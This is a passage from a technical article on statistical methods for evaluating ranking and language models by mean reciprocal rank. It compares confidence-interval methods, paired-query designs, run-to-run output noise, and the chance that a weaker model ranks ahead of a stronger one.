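The beta distribution is a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with two parameters that set its mean and spread. To match a measured MRR of m with an estimated standard error of e, we calculate t = m(1 − m)/e² − 1 and use the parameters mt and (1 − m)t. For the same test set, m = 0.97 and e = 0.0222, so the parameters are 56.4 and 1.7. The middle 95% of this curve runs from 0.914 to 0.997. If every query has the same score, e is 0 and t can't be calculated.

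Another option is the logit-t method, which calculates the interval on a stretched scale. It converts m to ln(m/(1 − m)), divides the standard error e by m(1 − m), applies the t interval, and converts the ends back to the original scale. In the example, 0.97 becomes 3.476 with a standard error of 0.762. The interval from 1.945 to 5.008 converts back to 0.875 to 0.993.

The Wilson interval, a standard method for the share of correct answers, can also serve for MRR. It contains every μ for which

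|m − μ| ≤ 1.96√(μ(1 − μ)/n).

This interval is usually somewhat too wide, because it uses μ(1 − μ), the largest possible variance of a reciprocal rank. But a reader can calculate it from a paper that reports only the MRR and n. In the example it runs from 0.880 to 0.993, and for a perfect score on 50 queries it runs from 0.929 to 1.

In repeated tests of the 0.97 model with 50 queries, the percentile bootstrap interval covers the true value 87% of the time, the Wilson interval 96%, and the logit-t interval 97%. Logit-t gives no interval when the model scores perfectly on a test set, so the 97% figure uses the Clopper–Pearson interval in those cases. That interval is calculated from exact binomial probabilities and also starts at 0.929 here.

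### Guarantees for any distribution

Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval with at least 95% coverage for independent scores between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution:

m ± √(ln 40/(2n)).

The interval is ±0.19 with 50 queries and ±0.043 with 1,000. Its width does not depend on σ, so it is just as wide for a very consistent model as for an erratic one.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, derived limits that use the measured variance V. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error on each side gives

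m ± (√(2V ln 80/n) + 7 ln 80/(3(n − 1))).

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows but is large for small test sets. With 50 queries, that term alone is 0.21, which is more than Hoeffding's entire margin. The empirical Bernstein interval becomes narrower than Hoeffding's at about 130 queries for the 0.97 model, and at about 3,300 for the model with an MRR of 0.553, because its σ is much larger.

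The table below compares all these intervals on the invented test set and on Mustru's 198 TREC-8 questions, where the measured MRR was 0.58.

| Method | 50 queries, MRR 0.97 | 198 queries, MRR 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.93 to 1.01 | 0.52 to 0.64 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.64 |
| BCa bootstrap, half of ties counted | 0.89 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.64 |
| Beta | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.64 |
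| Logit-t | 0.87 to 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.64 |
| Wilson | 0.88 to 0.99 | 0.51 to 0.65 |
| Hoeffding, cut at 1 | 0.78 to 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| Empirical Bernstein, cut at 1 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.44 to 0.72 |

The first five methods agree to two decimal places in the middle of the scale. The choice of method matters only for the near-perfect model, where the lower limit varies from 0.70 to 0.93.

### The dispute over small language-model benchmarks

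Researchers in language model evaluation have recently argued about the same problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem and the usual 1.96 interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated. The recommendation assumes many questions and covers fractional scores as well as right-or-wrong ones.

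Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many new benchmarks are too small for the normal approximation. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 test sets for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and repeated the experiment five times. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The percentile bootstrap, with 10,000 redraws per test set, also fell short. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior both came close to their nominal coverage. On two real benchmarks, with 20 and 15 questions, some of the normal intervals had zero width or extended beyond the possible range.

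The 92.5% figure averages over easy and hard cases. With 100 right-or-wrong questions, the normal interval has 94% coverage at a true accuracy of 0.5 but 80% at 0.97, so a single minimum number of questions is hard to defend. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, treats the central limit theorem as applicable above 100 questions, while Bowyer and colleagues advise against it below "a few hundred" in their paper's title. Both can be right, depending on the accuracy. Bowyer and colleagues still reject a fixed threshold, arguing that the alternatives are just as easy to apply and no worse on large test sets, so nobody needs to work out whether n is large enough.

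Bayesian intervals depend on the starting assumption, which is one objection to using them. Bowyer and colleagues tested this by simulating models that were mostly good or mostly bad while keeping the even starting assumption. The Bayesian intervals' coverage generally remained at least as good as the normal interval's.

Even with a large test set, approximate and exact tests can disagree about whether a borderline result is significant. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared two models on 10,042 questions and obtained a p-value of 0.049 from an approximate test and 0.054 from an exact one. The difference matters only if one treats 0.05 as a strict cutoff.

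Most of this evidence concerns right-or-wrong scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also simulated fractional scores between 0 and 1, which are closer to reciprocal ranks. The simulations used 14 score distributions, some with 70% of scores at exactly 0 or 1, and 2,000 test sets for each combination of distribution and test-set size.

| Nominal 95% interval | Coverage, n = 15 | Coverage, n = 50 | Coverage, n = 100 | Worst case, any n |
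|---|---|---|---|---|
| t interval | 87.9% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 37.6% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 86.2% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 37.4% |
| BCa bootstrap | 87.4% | 93.4% | 94.7% | 34.5% |
| Beta | 92.9% | 93.7% | 94.2% | 84.0% |
| Logit-t | 95.4% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 90.4% |

Arawjo recommends logit-t intervals for fractional scores and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 examples. *Spark-LLM-Eval* prefers BCa bootstrap intervals to percentile ones, particularly for skewed scores. In Arawjo's simulations, BCa was slightly better than the percentile method on average, but no better in the worst case.

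Miller's formula for the standard error applies unchanged to reciprocal ranks. Miller also warns against using √(m(1 − m)/n), the formula for right-or-wrong scores, on fractional scores. For the model with an MRR of 0.553, it would make the standard error 25% too large. The normal approximation also fails for MRRs near 0 or 1, because most of a very good model's reciprocal ranks are exactly 1 and most of a very bad model's are close to 0.

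The Bayesian method needs more care in choosing the prior. For scores with several possible outcomes, Bowyer and colleagues use a Dirichlet prior, and the uniform version has the same effect as adding one imaginary query with each outcome. Under MRR@10, a query has 11 possible outcomes (ten positions and a miss), so this prior adds 11 imaginary queries to the 50 in the example and lowers the estimate from 0.97 to 0.84. If each outcome instead gets a weight of 1/11, the prior counts as one query in total and the estimate is a more reasonable 0.956.

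### Choosing a method

The skewness γ of the scores gives a rough minimum for n. A 95% interval should miss the true value 2.5% of the time on each side. When σ is estimated from the same queries, skewness shifts about 0.085|γ|/√n of the miss probability from one side to the other. Keeping the miss rate on each side between 1.5% and 3.5% requires n to be at least about 72γ². For a model that either ranks the answer first or misses it, γ = (1 − 2μ)/√(μ(1 − μ)), which gives these minimums.

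| True MRR | Skewness (size) | Queries needed for the normal interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.9 | 55 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 1.5 | 160 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 2.7 | 510 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 4.1 | 1,200 |
| 0.03 or 0.97 | 5.5 | 2,200 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 9.8 | 6,900 |

Other models with the same MRR can have more or less skewed scores, so it is better to calculate γ from the test set's individual scores if they are available. This estimate is unreliable when only a handful of queries have scores that differ from the rest.

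The normal interval is good enough above these sizes, as with an MRR of 0.35 on the 6,980 MS MARCO queries. Below them, and for any test set with fewer than 100 queries, logit-t is the best choice, with Clopper–Pearson as the fallback when all scores are 0 or all are 1. The Wilson interval is useful when a paper gives only the MRR and the number of queries.

The bootstrap is most useful when queries come in uneven groups, provided there are at least a few hundred groups and the MRR is not close to 0 or 1. Hoeffding's interval suits someone who needs a guarantee and can accept a margin that is often more than one and a half times as wide. The empirical Bernstein interval is worth considering only for thousands of queries, or for a few hundred with a small σ. With fewer than 15 queries, Arawjo's software reports no statistics, and listing the individual ranks is more informative than any interval.

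## How does testing both models on the same queries reduce the noise?

When two models answer the same queries, an unusually easy or hard sample raises or lowers both scores together, so much of the sampling noise cancels in the difference between them. This typically cuts the variance of the measured gap by about half.

### The variance of a difference

For each query, the paired difference (D) is model A's reciprocal rank minus model B's. Its mean over all queries in the population is the true gap (δ), and its average over the n test queries is the difference between the two measured MRRs. The standard error of that difference is therefore σ_D/√n, where σ_D is the standard deviation of D.

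To see how σ_D depends on the two models' own standard deviations, let a and b be their reciprocal ranks on a random query. Then

D − δ = (a − μ_A) − (b − μ_B).

Squaring the right-hand side gives (a − μ_A)² + (b − μ_B)² − 2(a − μ_A)(b − μ_B). Over the population, the first two terms average σ_A² and σ_B². The product in the last term averages ρσ_Aσ_B, by the definition of correlation. Therefore

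σ_D² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

If each model had its own random set of queries, the covariance term would be zero and the two variances would add. For two models with the same σ, the variance of the difference is 2σ² with separate sets and 2σ²(1 − ρ) with a shared one. Separate sets therefore need 1/(1 − ρ) times as many queries per model for the same precision. That is twice as many at ρ = 0.5 and ten times as many at ρ = 0.9.

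Nicholls (2016), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2*, derives the same formula and points out its limits. Since ρ lies between −1 and 1, σ_D lies between |σ_A − σ_B| and σ_A + σ_B. If a paper reports only the two separate standard errors, the noise in the gap could be anywhere in that range. With the individual scores, σ_D can be computed directly from the list of differences, without knowing ρ.

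### A joint example

Suppose two models compare as follows.

| Outcome | Share of queries | D | Squared distance from δ | Part of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reciprocal rank | 70% | 0 | 0.001 | 0.4% |
| A first, B second | 10% | 0.5 | 0.221 | 13.5% |
| B first, A second | 8% | −0.5 | 0.281 | 13.7% |
| A first, B misses | 7% | 1 | 0.941 | 40.1% |
| B first, A misses | 5% | −1 | 1.061 | 32.3% |

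The true gap is 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.03. The mean of D² is 0.165, so the variance of D is 0.165 − 0.03² = 0.164 and σ_D is 0.405, more than 13 times the gap.

The 12% of queries on which one model ranks the answer first and the other misses it account for 72% of the variance. Swaps between first and second place are more common but account for only 27%, because the models' reciprocal ranks then differ by 0.5 instead of 1, which makes the squared difference a quarter as large.

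The table doesn't show where the two models rank the answer when they tie. Those ranks don't affect σ_D, but they do affect ρ. Suppose both models rank the answer first on 40% of all queries, both rank it second on 10%, and both miss it on 20%. The true MRRs are then 0.66 and 0.63, the standard deviations are 0.424 and 0.428, and ρ is 0.55. With separate query sets, the standard deviation of the difference would be √(0.179 + 0.183) = 0.602 instead of 0.405. A shared set of 1,000 queries gives the gap a standard error of 0.0128, and separate sets would need about 2,200 queries per model to match it.

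### Why the correlation is usually positive

Some queries are hard for nearly every model, perhaps because the wording is vague or the collection contains no good answer. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) describes both easy and hard extremes from a test with documents in Chinese, Persian and Russian. On one Persian topic, three quarters of the submitted runs scored above 0.80 on NDCG@20. On two Chinese topics, every run scored 0, probably because the collection had no relevant documents. Scores on topics like these mostly reflect how hard the test is, so they provide very little evidence about which system is better.

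Ferro and Silvello (2016), in *A General Linear Mixed Models Approach to Study System Component Effects*, describe a system's score on a topic as the sum of a topic effect, a system effect and an interaction between the two. They note that scores vary more between topics than between systems. Suppose the topic effect has variance t, and each system's interaction has variance v and is independent of the other's. Each system's scores then have variance t + v, and the correlation between the two systems' scores is t/(t + v). The topic effect is the same for both systems, so it cancels in the difference D. The remaining variance is 2v, which comes only from topics that suit one system better than the other.

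Closely related models tend to have the highest correlations. Kotawala measured ρ for pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten of a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions, and found values from 0.45 to 0.99. The two models with a correlation of 0.99 have nearly the same name (CalmeRys-78B-Orpo and calme-2.4-rys-78b), and there were only 52 questions that one got right and the other got wrong. But their accuracies differed by just 0.1 percentage points, so even this little noise was too much to establish which was better.

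A positive correlation isn't guaranteed. If both models in the joint example ranked the answer second on every tied query, σ_D would still be 0.405 but ρ would be −0.63. The shared set would then give a noisier difference than separate sets, whose difference would have a standard deviation of only 0.317. This case is artificial because it requires two models that never succeed together or fail together. Nicholls considers positive correlation more common, because researchers often compare small variants of one method.

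### Overlapping error bars

Checking whether two models' separate 95% intervals overlap, as people often do, can miss a significant difference. Suppose a test of the joint example has 1,000 queries that match the population exactly. A's interval runs from 0.634 to 0.686 and B's from 0.603 to 0.657, so they overlap considerably. But the 95% interval for the gap between the models runs from 0.005 to 0.055, which excludes 0.

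The overlap check effectively adds the two margins of error, so for this test it would require a gap of 0.053. The correct threshold is 0.025 with the shared query set. With separate sets it would be 0.037, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists "overlap means no significant difference" among false readings of confidence intervals. The mistake is common. When Nicholls showed scientists a bar chart of two independent results with overlapping bars, in uncontrolled polls, a large majority wrongly called the results statistically equivalent.

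Another rule of thumb requires the two means to be about three standard errors apart. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* gives this rule for separate groups of test subjects, where the threshold is 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8 standard errors. When both models are tested on the same queries and their scores have a correlation of 0.55, 1.9 standard errors are enough.

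Nicholls gives an example with a larger effect. Method A scores 5 and method B scores 4, each with a margin of error of 1. If the errors were independent, the margin for the difference would be 1.41, so a lead of 1 would not be significant. But suppose both scores are averages over the same ten test cases, and A won all ten. If the methods were equally good, A would win all ten only about once in a thousand times.

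Error bars are still informative in two cases. If they don't overlap, the difference is significant whatever the correlation ρ, because σ_D can't exceed σ_A + σ_B. If one bar lies inside the other, the difference can't be significant. In all other cases, significance depends on ρ. A leaderboard can't solve this problem by giving each model a better error bar. As Wang points out, the measured difference between two similar models may have little noise while the difference between either of them and a third model has a lot, and one bar per model can't represent both.

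### How many queries pairing saves in practice

Kotawala compared five language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which gives 40 comparisons. For each one, Kotawala calculated the number of questions needed to detect the observed gap, with and without pairing. The paired design always needed fewer questions, by a median factor of 2.15. The factor ranged from 1.33 to 5.39, with the middle half of the comparisons between 1.60 and 2.75. These factors closely match 1/(1 − ρ), so the median corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.53. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's formula for the number of questions is paired and already subtracts the covariance.

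Wang reached a similar figure from many more comparisons. On most benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference was about the same as the variance of one model's score, which implies a correlation of 0.5 if the two models have equal variances. This rule is useful when a paper reports only average scores, but it can badly overstate the noise for closely related models. For the two models that 52 questions separated, the actual variance was about one-fiftieth of what the rule predicts.

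A smaller standard error doesn't always change which differences are significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) tested six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 0.016 to 0.013, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.35 between two models' scores. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly at the 5% level with or without pairing, because pairing lowered the threshold from about 3.2 percentage points to 2.5 and no pair had a difference between those values. Pairing did make a joint test of all six models much more decisive, lowering its p-value from 0.013 to 0.0005.

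When queries come in groups, correlation between values of D in the same group can undo some of the saving in queries. Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as groups, with about 859 questions in each. For one pair of models, a within-group correlation of just 0.036 multiplied the required number of questions by 31.5, from 433 to 13,621. As with a single model's score, this correction applies only if the groups are sampled from a larger set.

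### An error of a factor of two

Adapting an unpaired calculation can easily underestimate the required number of queries by half. The variance of the difference between the two models' scores is 2σ²(1 − ρ), with the 2 because both models' scores vary. Some formulas start from the variance of one model, σ², so multiplying their result by 1 − ρ adjusts for pairing but leaves out the 2.

In Kotawala's example, two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.3. An 80% chance of detecting the difference takes 1,028 questions, but the shortcut gives 515. Across the 40 leaderboard pairs, the shortcut gave between 0.487 and 0.562 times the correct number. A test planned with the shortcut to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference would have only about a 51% chance.

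Kotawala names three sources that can lead to this error: a 1988 textbook by Jacob Cohen, the program G*Power, and the pwr package for the statistical language R. Kotawala seems to be wrong about pwr. UVA StatLab's *Proportion tests* shows that the package gives 567 people per group for proportions of 5% and 10% and a 90% chance of detection. A formula with only one group's variance would give 284, so the package already includes the 2, and multiplying its result by 1 − ρ is roughly correct. Calculating σ_D directly from the paired differences avoids the question.

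All the real data in Kotawala's paper are right-or-wrong scores. But the formula for σ_D², the saving of 1/(1 − ρ) for models with equal σ, and the factor-of-two error follow from algebra, so they also hold for reciprocal ranks. In simulations with fractional scores, the paired formula gave a sample size within 6% of what a bootstrap test needed. The median saving of 2.15 is specific to the paper's models and tasks, and correlations in MRR comparisons may be higher or lower.

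For right-or-wrong scores, σ_D² equals the share of queries on which the models disagree, minus δ². For reciprocal ranks, this formula gives only an upper limit, because many disagreements are small. In the joint example, the models disagree on 30% of queries, so the limit is 0.299, while the true variance is 0.164.

### Models whose output varies between runs

A conventional retrieval model returns the same list every time it receives the same query, but a language model that rewrites queries or reorders documents may return different lists. Its reciprocal rank then varies with both the choice of queries and the randomness of its output.

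For a given query, let m be the model's average reciprocal rank over many runs and w the variance between runs. If a model ranks the answer first half the time and second half the time, m is 0.75 and w is 0.0625. Over all queries,

σ² = Var(m) + E[w].

The first term is the query noise and the second is the output noise. Averaging K runs per query divides only the output noise by K. For two models on the same queries,

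σ_D² = Var(m_A − m_B) + (E[w_A] + E[w_B])/K.

Pairing and averaging reduce different parts of the variance. Pairing removes shared difficulty from the first term, but it can't reduce the second, because the two models' random choices are independent. Once pairing has made the query noise small, most of the remaining noise may come from the models' outputs.

If two-thirds of the variance of 0.164 in the joint example were output noise, averaging four runs of each model would halve the total variance and reduce σ_D from 0.405 to 0.286. This would help as much as doubling the number of queries. Unlimited runs would reduce σ_D only to 0.234.

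Wang measured both kinds of noise on language-model benchmarks. The table gives typical results for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when the models solve about half of them.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6% | 12% |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4% | 8% |
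| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2% | 2–4% |

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang had about 1,000 answers per model and problem. In paired comparisons, the standard error from output noise was about twice that from query noise, so averaging over answers could reduce the total standard error by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2. For two training runs that started from the same model, tested on 500 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from output noise was about six times that from query noise. Averaging over five successive checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) raised the gap between the runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. This is almost exactly the 2.1-fold increase that the formula predicts.

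Averaging helps much less when query noise dominates. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) generated 20 variants of each of 100 question templates. Going from 5 variants to 10 reduced the standard error of a model's score by 6%, and going from 10 to 20 reduced it by another 3%. Adding more variants beyond 20, however many, could not have reduced it by more than 3.4%. These figures are for one model's score. In a paired comparison, the difficulty that templates have for both models would cancel, so extra variants would probably help more.

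Averaging over repeated outputs for each query is a better way to reduce noise than making the model less random. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's output is, just to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across true-or-false questions, so the query variance is 1/12 and the output variance is 1/6. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, which removes the output variance but raises the query variance to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and averaging over repeated outputs can no longer reduce it. Wang found the same pattern in results from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from the outputs at a temperature of 0.8 and from the queries at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

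Miller also calculates the benefit of averaging several answers per question in a paired test of 198 questions. Averaging ten answers instead of using one lowers the smallest gap the test can detect 80% of the time from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. These figures are slightly off because the paper gives the paired query variance as 1/9, but a correlation of 0.5 makes it 1/12. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8, so averaging helps slightly more than Miller says.

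For each query, the evaluator averages each model's reciprocal ranks over its K runs and subtracts one model's average from the other's. The evaluator then calculates σ_D from the n differences. Treating the K runs as extra queries would make the standard error too small. As with tied scores, the evaluator has to average reciprocal ranks, not positions.

An evaluator only needs to separate the two kinds of noise to decide how many runs to do. The variance of the averaged differences still contains some output noise, so the evaluator has to subtract (E[w_A] + E[w_B])/K to get the variance due to the queries. With five answers per problem on MATH500, Wang found that omitting this correction caused an error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

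If new queries with known answers are easy to obtain, it is better to use a fixed number of runs on them than on repeats. Running 250 queries four times gives the same output noise as running 1,000 queries once, but four times the query variance. Repeated runs are useful mainly when labelled queries are scarce or expensive.

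## How likely is it that the weaker model comes out ahead?

The chance that the weaker model scores higher depends mainly on the true gap between the models divided by the standard error of the measured gap. In the joint example from the previous section, model A's true MRR is 0.03 higher than model B's. B scores higher in about 27% of tests with 50 queries and about 1% of tests with 1,000.

### The formula

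For independent queries, the measured gap has a mean of δ and a standard error of σ_D/√n. Model B comes out ahead when the measured gap is negative, so the measured gap has to fall below its mean by more than δ, which is δ√n/σ_D standard errors. The normal curve then gives

wrong-order probability ≈ Φ(−δ√n/σ_D).

*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 data tables for comparing prediction methods, includes the same derivation, with tables in place of queries. It first assumes that every method has independent noise of the same size, so σ_D = σ√2. It then gives each pair of methods its own σ_D, because two methods may suit different kinds of table.

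The table below applies the formula to the joint example, where σ_D is 0.405. The second and third columns come from the actual distribution of the paired differences. The last two columns are explained later.

| Queries | B ahead | Exact tie | Formula | Small-gap approximation | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32.9% | 15.9% | 40.7% | 40.7% | 99.6% |
| 50 | 27.0% | 6.1% | 30.0% | 29.1% | 97.8% |
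| 100 | 21.1% | 3.8% | 22.9% | 20.5% | 95.6% |
| 200 | 13.7% | 2.0% | 14.7% | 8.2% | 91.4% |
| 500 | 4.6% | 0.6% | 4.9% | none | 79.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% | none | 63.8% |
| 2,000 | 0.04% | under 0.01% | 0.05% | none | 40.7% |

### Small gaps and large gaps

When the true gap is much smaller than its standard error, the test is close to a coin toss. Near its centre the normal curve has a height of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so

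wrong-order probability ≈ 1/2 − δ√n/(σ_D√(2π)).

This is accurate to within one percentage point when the gap is less than about half a standard error. In this range, the probability that the weaker model comes out ahead falls slowly as queries are added. In the joint example, going from 10 queries to 20 lowers it only from 41% to 37%.

For a gap of two standard errors or more, a different approximation is better. Writing z for δ√n/σ_D,

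wrong-order probability ≈ e^(−z²/2)/(z√(2π)).

The exponent z²/2 equals nδ²/(2σ_D²), so it grows in proportion to the number of queries. In the joint example, every 840 extra queries divide the exponential term by ten. Doubling the test from 1,000 queries to 2,000 makes the weaker model about 20 times less likely to come out ahead.

The error rate for a whole leaderboard falls much more slowly than for any one pair, because a leaderboard usually contains pairs with all sizes of gap. As n grows, the pairs with large gaps are soon ordered correctly, and most of the remaining errors come from pairs whose gaps are smaller than about one standard error. If gaps near zero are spread evenly, the number of such pairs shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. *STRABLE* extrapolates from disjoint halves and smaller subsets of its benchmark to estimate that 6.9% of pairs are in the wrong order with 27 tables,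 4.9% with 54 and 3.5% with 108. These estimates fit the 1/√n pattern, since each doubling divides the share by about √2. The paper's theory also predicts an exponential decline, set by the closest pair, but that would only become visible with many more tables.

### Exact ties

The normal formula gives ties zero probability because it treats the difference between the models as continuous, but ties are common with few queries. In the joint example, most paired differences are 0 and the rest are 0.5 or 1 in size, so they often sum to exactly 0. With a single query, B is ahead 13% of the time, the models tie 70% of the time, and A is ahead 17% of the time.

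The formula effectively counts half of the ties as wrong. With ten queries, B is ahead 32.9% of the time and half of the ties add another 8.0%, for a total of 40.9%, close to the formula's 40.7%. Counting half of the ties is right for someone who breaks them by flipping a coin. A leaderboard that lists tied models in order of submission will rank B above A 32.9% of the time if A was submitted first and 48.9% of the time if B was.

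For larger tests, the chance of a tie depends on how finely the total difference between the models' scores can vary. In the joint example, this total moves in steps of 0.5. Its standard deviation grows as √n, so it spreads over more possible values as n grows and is less likely to be exactly zero. Models that also rank answers third, seventh or ninth tie less often because the total can take many more values. Two nearly identical models can still tie on a large test if they differ on only a handful of queries.

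### A bound without the normal curve

MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives a one-sided limit for a sum S of independent quantities, the i-th of which lies between aᵢ and bᵢ:

P(S − E[S] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²).

To apply it, let S be the sum of B's reciprocal ranks minus A's. Its mean is −nδ, so B can tie or lead only if S exceeds its mean by at least t = nδ. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each squared range is 4 and their sum is 4n. Therefore

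P(B ties or leads) ≤ exp(−2n²δ²/(4n)) = exp(−nδ²/2).

Like the Hoeffding interval for a single model, this bound holds for any distribution of ranks, but it is very loose. With 1,000 queries in the joint example, the bound is 0.64, while the true probability is about 0.01. The bound doesn't fall to 0.01 until there are about 10,200 queries.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose here mostly because it has to allow for a variance as large as 1, the maximum for differences between −1 and 1. The actual variance is 0.164, so the exponent should be about six times as large. Replacing nδ²/2 with nδ²/(2σ_D²) lowers 0.64 to 0.064. The rest of the looseness comes from lacking the normal approximation's factor of 1/(z√(2π)), which is 0.17 here and lowers 0.064 to 0.011. According to *On Hoeffding’s inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), Hoeffding's 1963 bounds lack factors of this kind, and nobody improved them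 until Talagrand inserted some in 1995.

If σ_D is known, Bernstein's inequality gives a limit of 0.076 for the same test. Hoeffding's bound is useful mainly when δ is large or nothing is known about the variance.

### When only the measured gap is known

The formula above assumes that the true gap is known. In practice, an evaluator has only a measured gap and wants to know how likely it is that the true order is reversed. Urbano and Marrero call this the "probability of discordance" in *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation between the Test Collection Results*. Their simplest estimate puts the measured gap and the estimated σ_D into the same formula, but uses Student's t distribution instead of the normal distribution. They also tried another way of estimating σ_D, the bootstrap, and a smoothed bootstrap.

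They tested these estimates on 30,000 simulated test collections of 10 to 100 topics, modelled on three TREC collections, with average precision as the score. The simulation fixed each system's true mean, so they could count the pairs of systems that were in the wrong order. The estimates, added up over all pairs, predicted the share of wrongly ordered pairs to within about 3 percentage points with 10 topics and within 2 with 50. All four methods tended to be too optimistic, especially with few topics, and the plain bootstrap was the most optimistic for most collection sizes.

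The estimate is optimistic partly because it treats every true gap as equally likely in advance. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries has the σ_D of the joint example and measures a gap of 0.03. Under the formula, the chance of a reversed order is 1%. But if competing models usually differ by only about 0.01 (a normal distribution of true gaps with that standard deviation), a measured gap of 0.03 is probably due in large part to luck. Taking this into account raises the chance of a reversed order to 7.5%.

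### From strength to MRR

We can relate a difference in quality to a gap in MRR by describing each model's strength with a single number. In the simplest version, this number is p, the probability that the model places the correct answer at a given position if it hasn't already placed it higher in the list. The correct answer's position R then follows a geometric distribution, with P(R = r) = p(1 − p)^(r−1).

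The true MRR is the sum of these probabilities divided by r. Since x + x²/2 + x³/3 + … = −ln(1 − x), setting x = 1 − p gives

μ = (p/(1 − p)) × Σ (1 − p)^r/r = −p ln p/(1 − p).

For the mean squared reciprocal rank, the sum has r² in place of r. Mathematicians call the function Li₂(x) = x + x²/4 + x³/9 + … the dilogarithm, and

E[1/R²] = p·Li₂(1 − p)/(1 − p).

At p = 0.50, for example, the true MRR is ln 2, or 0.693. Li₂(0.5) is 0.582, so the variance is 0.582 − 0.480 = 0.102 and σ is 0.319.

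If a second model has p = 0.52, its true MRR is 0.708, and the true gap δ is 0.015. We can get nearly the same figure from the slope of μ, which is

μ′(p) = (p − 1 − ln p)/(1 − p)².

The slope μ′ is 0.773 at p = 0.50, so a strength gap of 0.02 produces a true gap of about 0.0155. In general, a small strength gap Δ produces a true gap of δ ≈ μ′Δ, and the wrong-order probability is about Φ(−μ′Δ√n/σ_D). To keep this probability constant, the number of queries n must grow as 1/Δ², so halving the strength gap requires four times as many queries.

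If the two models' reciprocal ranks have a correlation of 0.5, σ_D is 0.317. The model with p = 0.50 comes out ahead of the one with p = 0.52 in about 32% of tests with 100 queries, 14% with 500, 6.4% with 1,000 and 1.6% with 2,000.

The geometric model treats all queries as equally hard, which makes complete failures too rare. At p = 0.49, only 3.4% of answers would fall below fifth place. The Mustru program described earlier ranked 49% of its answers first but failed to place 28% in the top five. For Mustru's MRR of 0.58, the geometric formula gives a σ of 0.34, but the actual σ was 0.44. The required number of queries grows with σ², which is about 70% larger here than the geometric model implies.

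### A model of competing scores

A second model of strength allows for easy and hard queries. A ranking program scores each candidate and sorts by score. Suppose the scores of M wrong candidates, or distractors, are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correct answer's score X has the same distribution but with mean s, the strength. Queries where X is low are hard because many distractors score higher than the correct answer.

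If X equals x, each distractor scores higher with probability q = Φ(−x). The number that do so, K, follows a binomial distribution, Bin(M, q), and the rank is 1 + K. To find the expected reciprocal rank, we use the fact that the number of ways to choose k of M distractors, divided by k + 1, equals the number of ways to choose k + 1 of M + 1, divided by M + 1. The sum over k then becomes a binomial sum with only its first term missing:

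E[1/(1 + K)] = (1 − (1 − q)^(M+1))/((M + 1)q).

The true MRR μ(s) is the average of this over the normal distribution of X. Computing it requires numerical integration, except at s = 0, where the correct answer is no different from a distractor, so μ(0) is the random baseline from earlier, H_{M+1}/(M + 1). With 99 distractors, the model gives these values.

| Strength s | True MRR | σ | Slope μ′ | μ′/σ |
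|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

At s = 2, a strength gap of 0.05 produces a true gap of about 0.017. As in the geometric model, δ is close to μ′Δ, so the required number of queries grows as 1/Δ².

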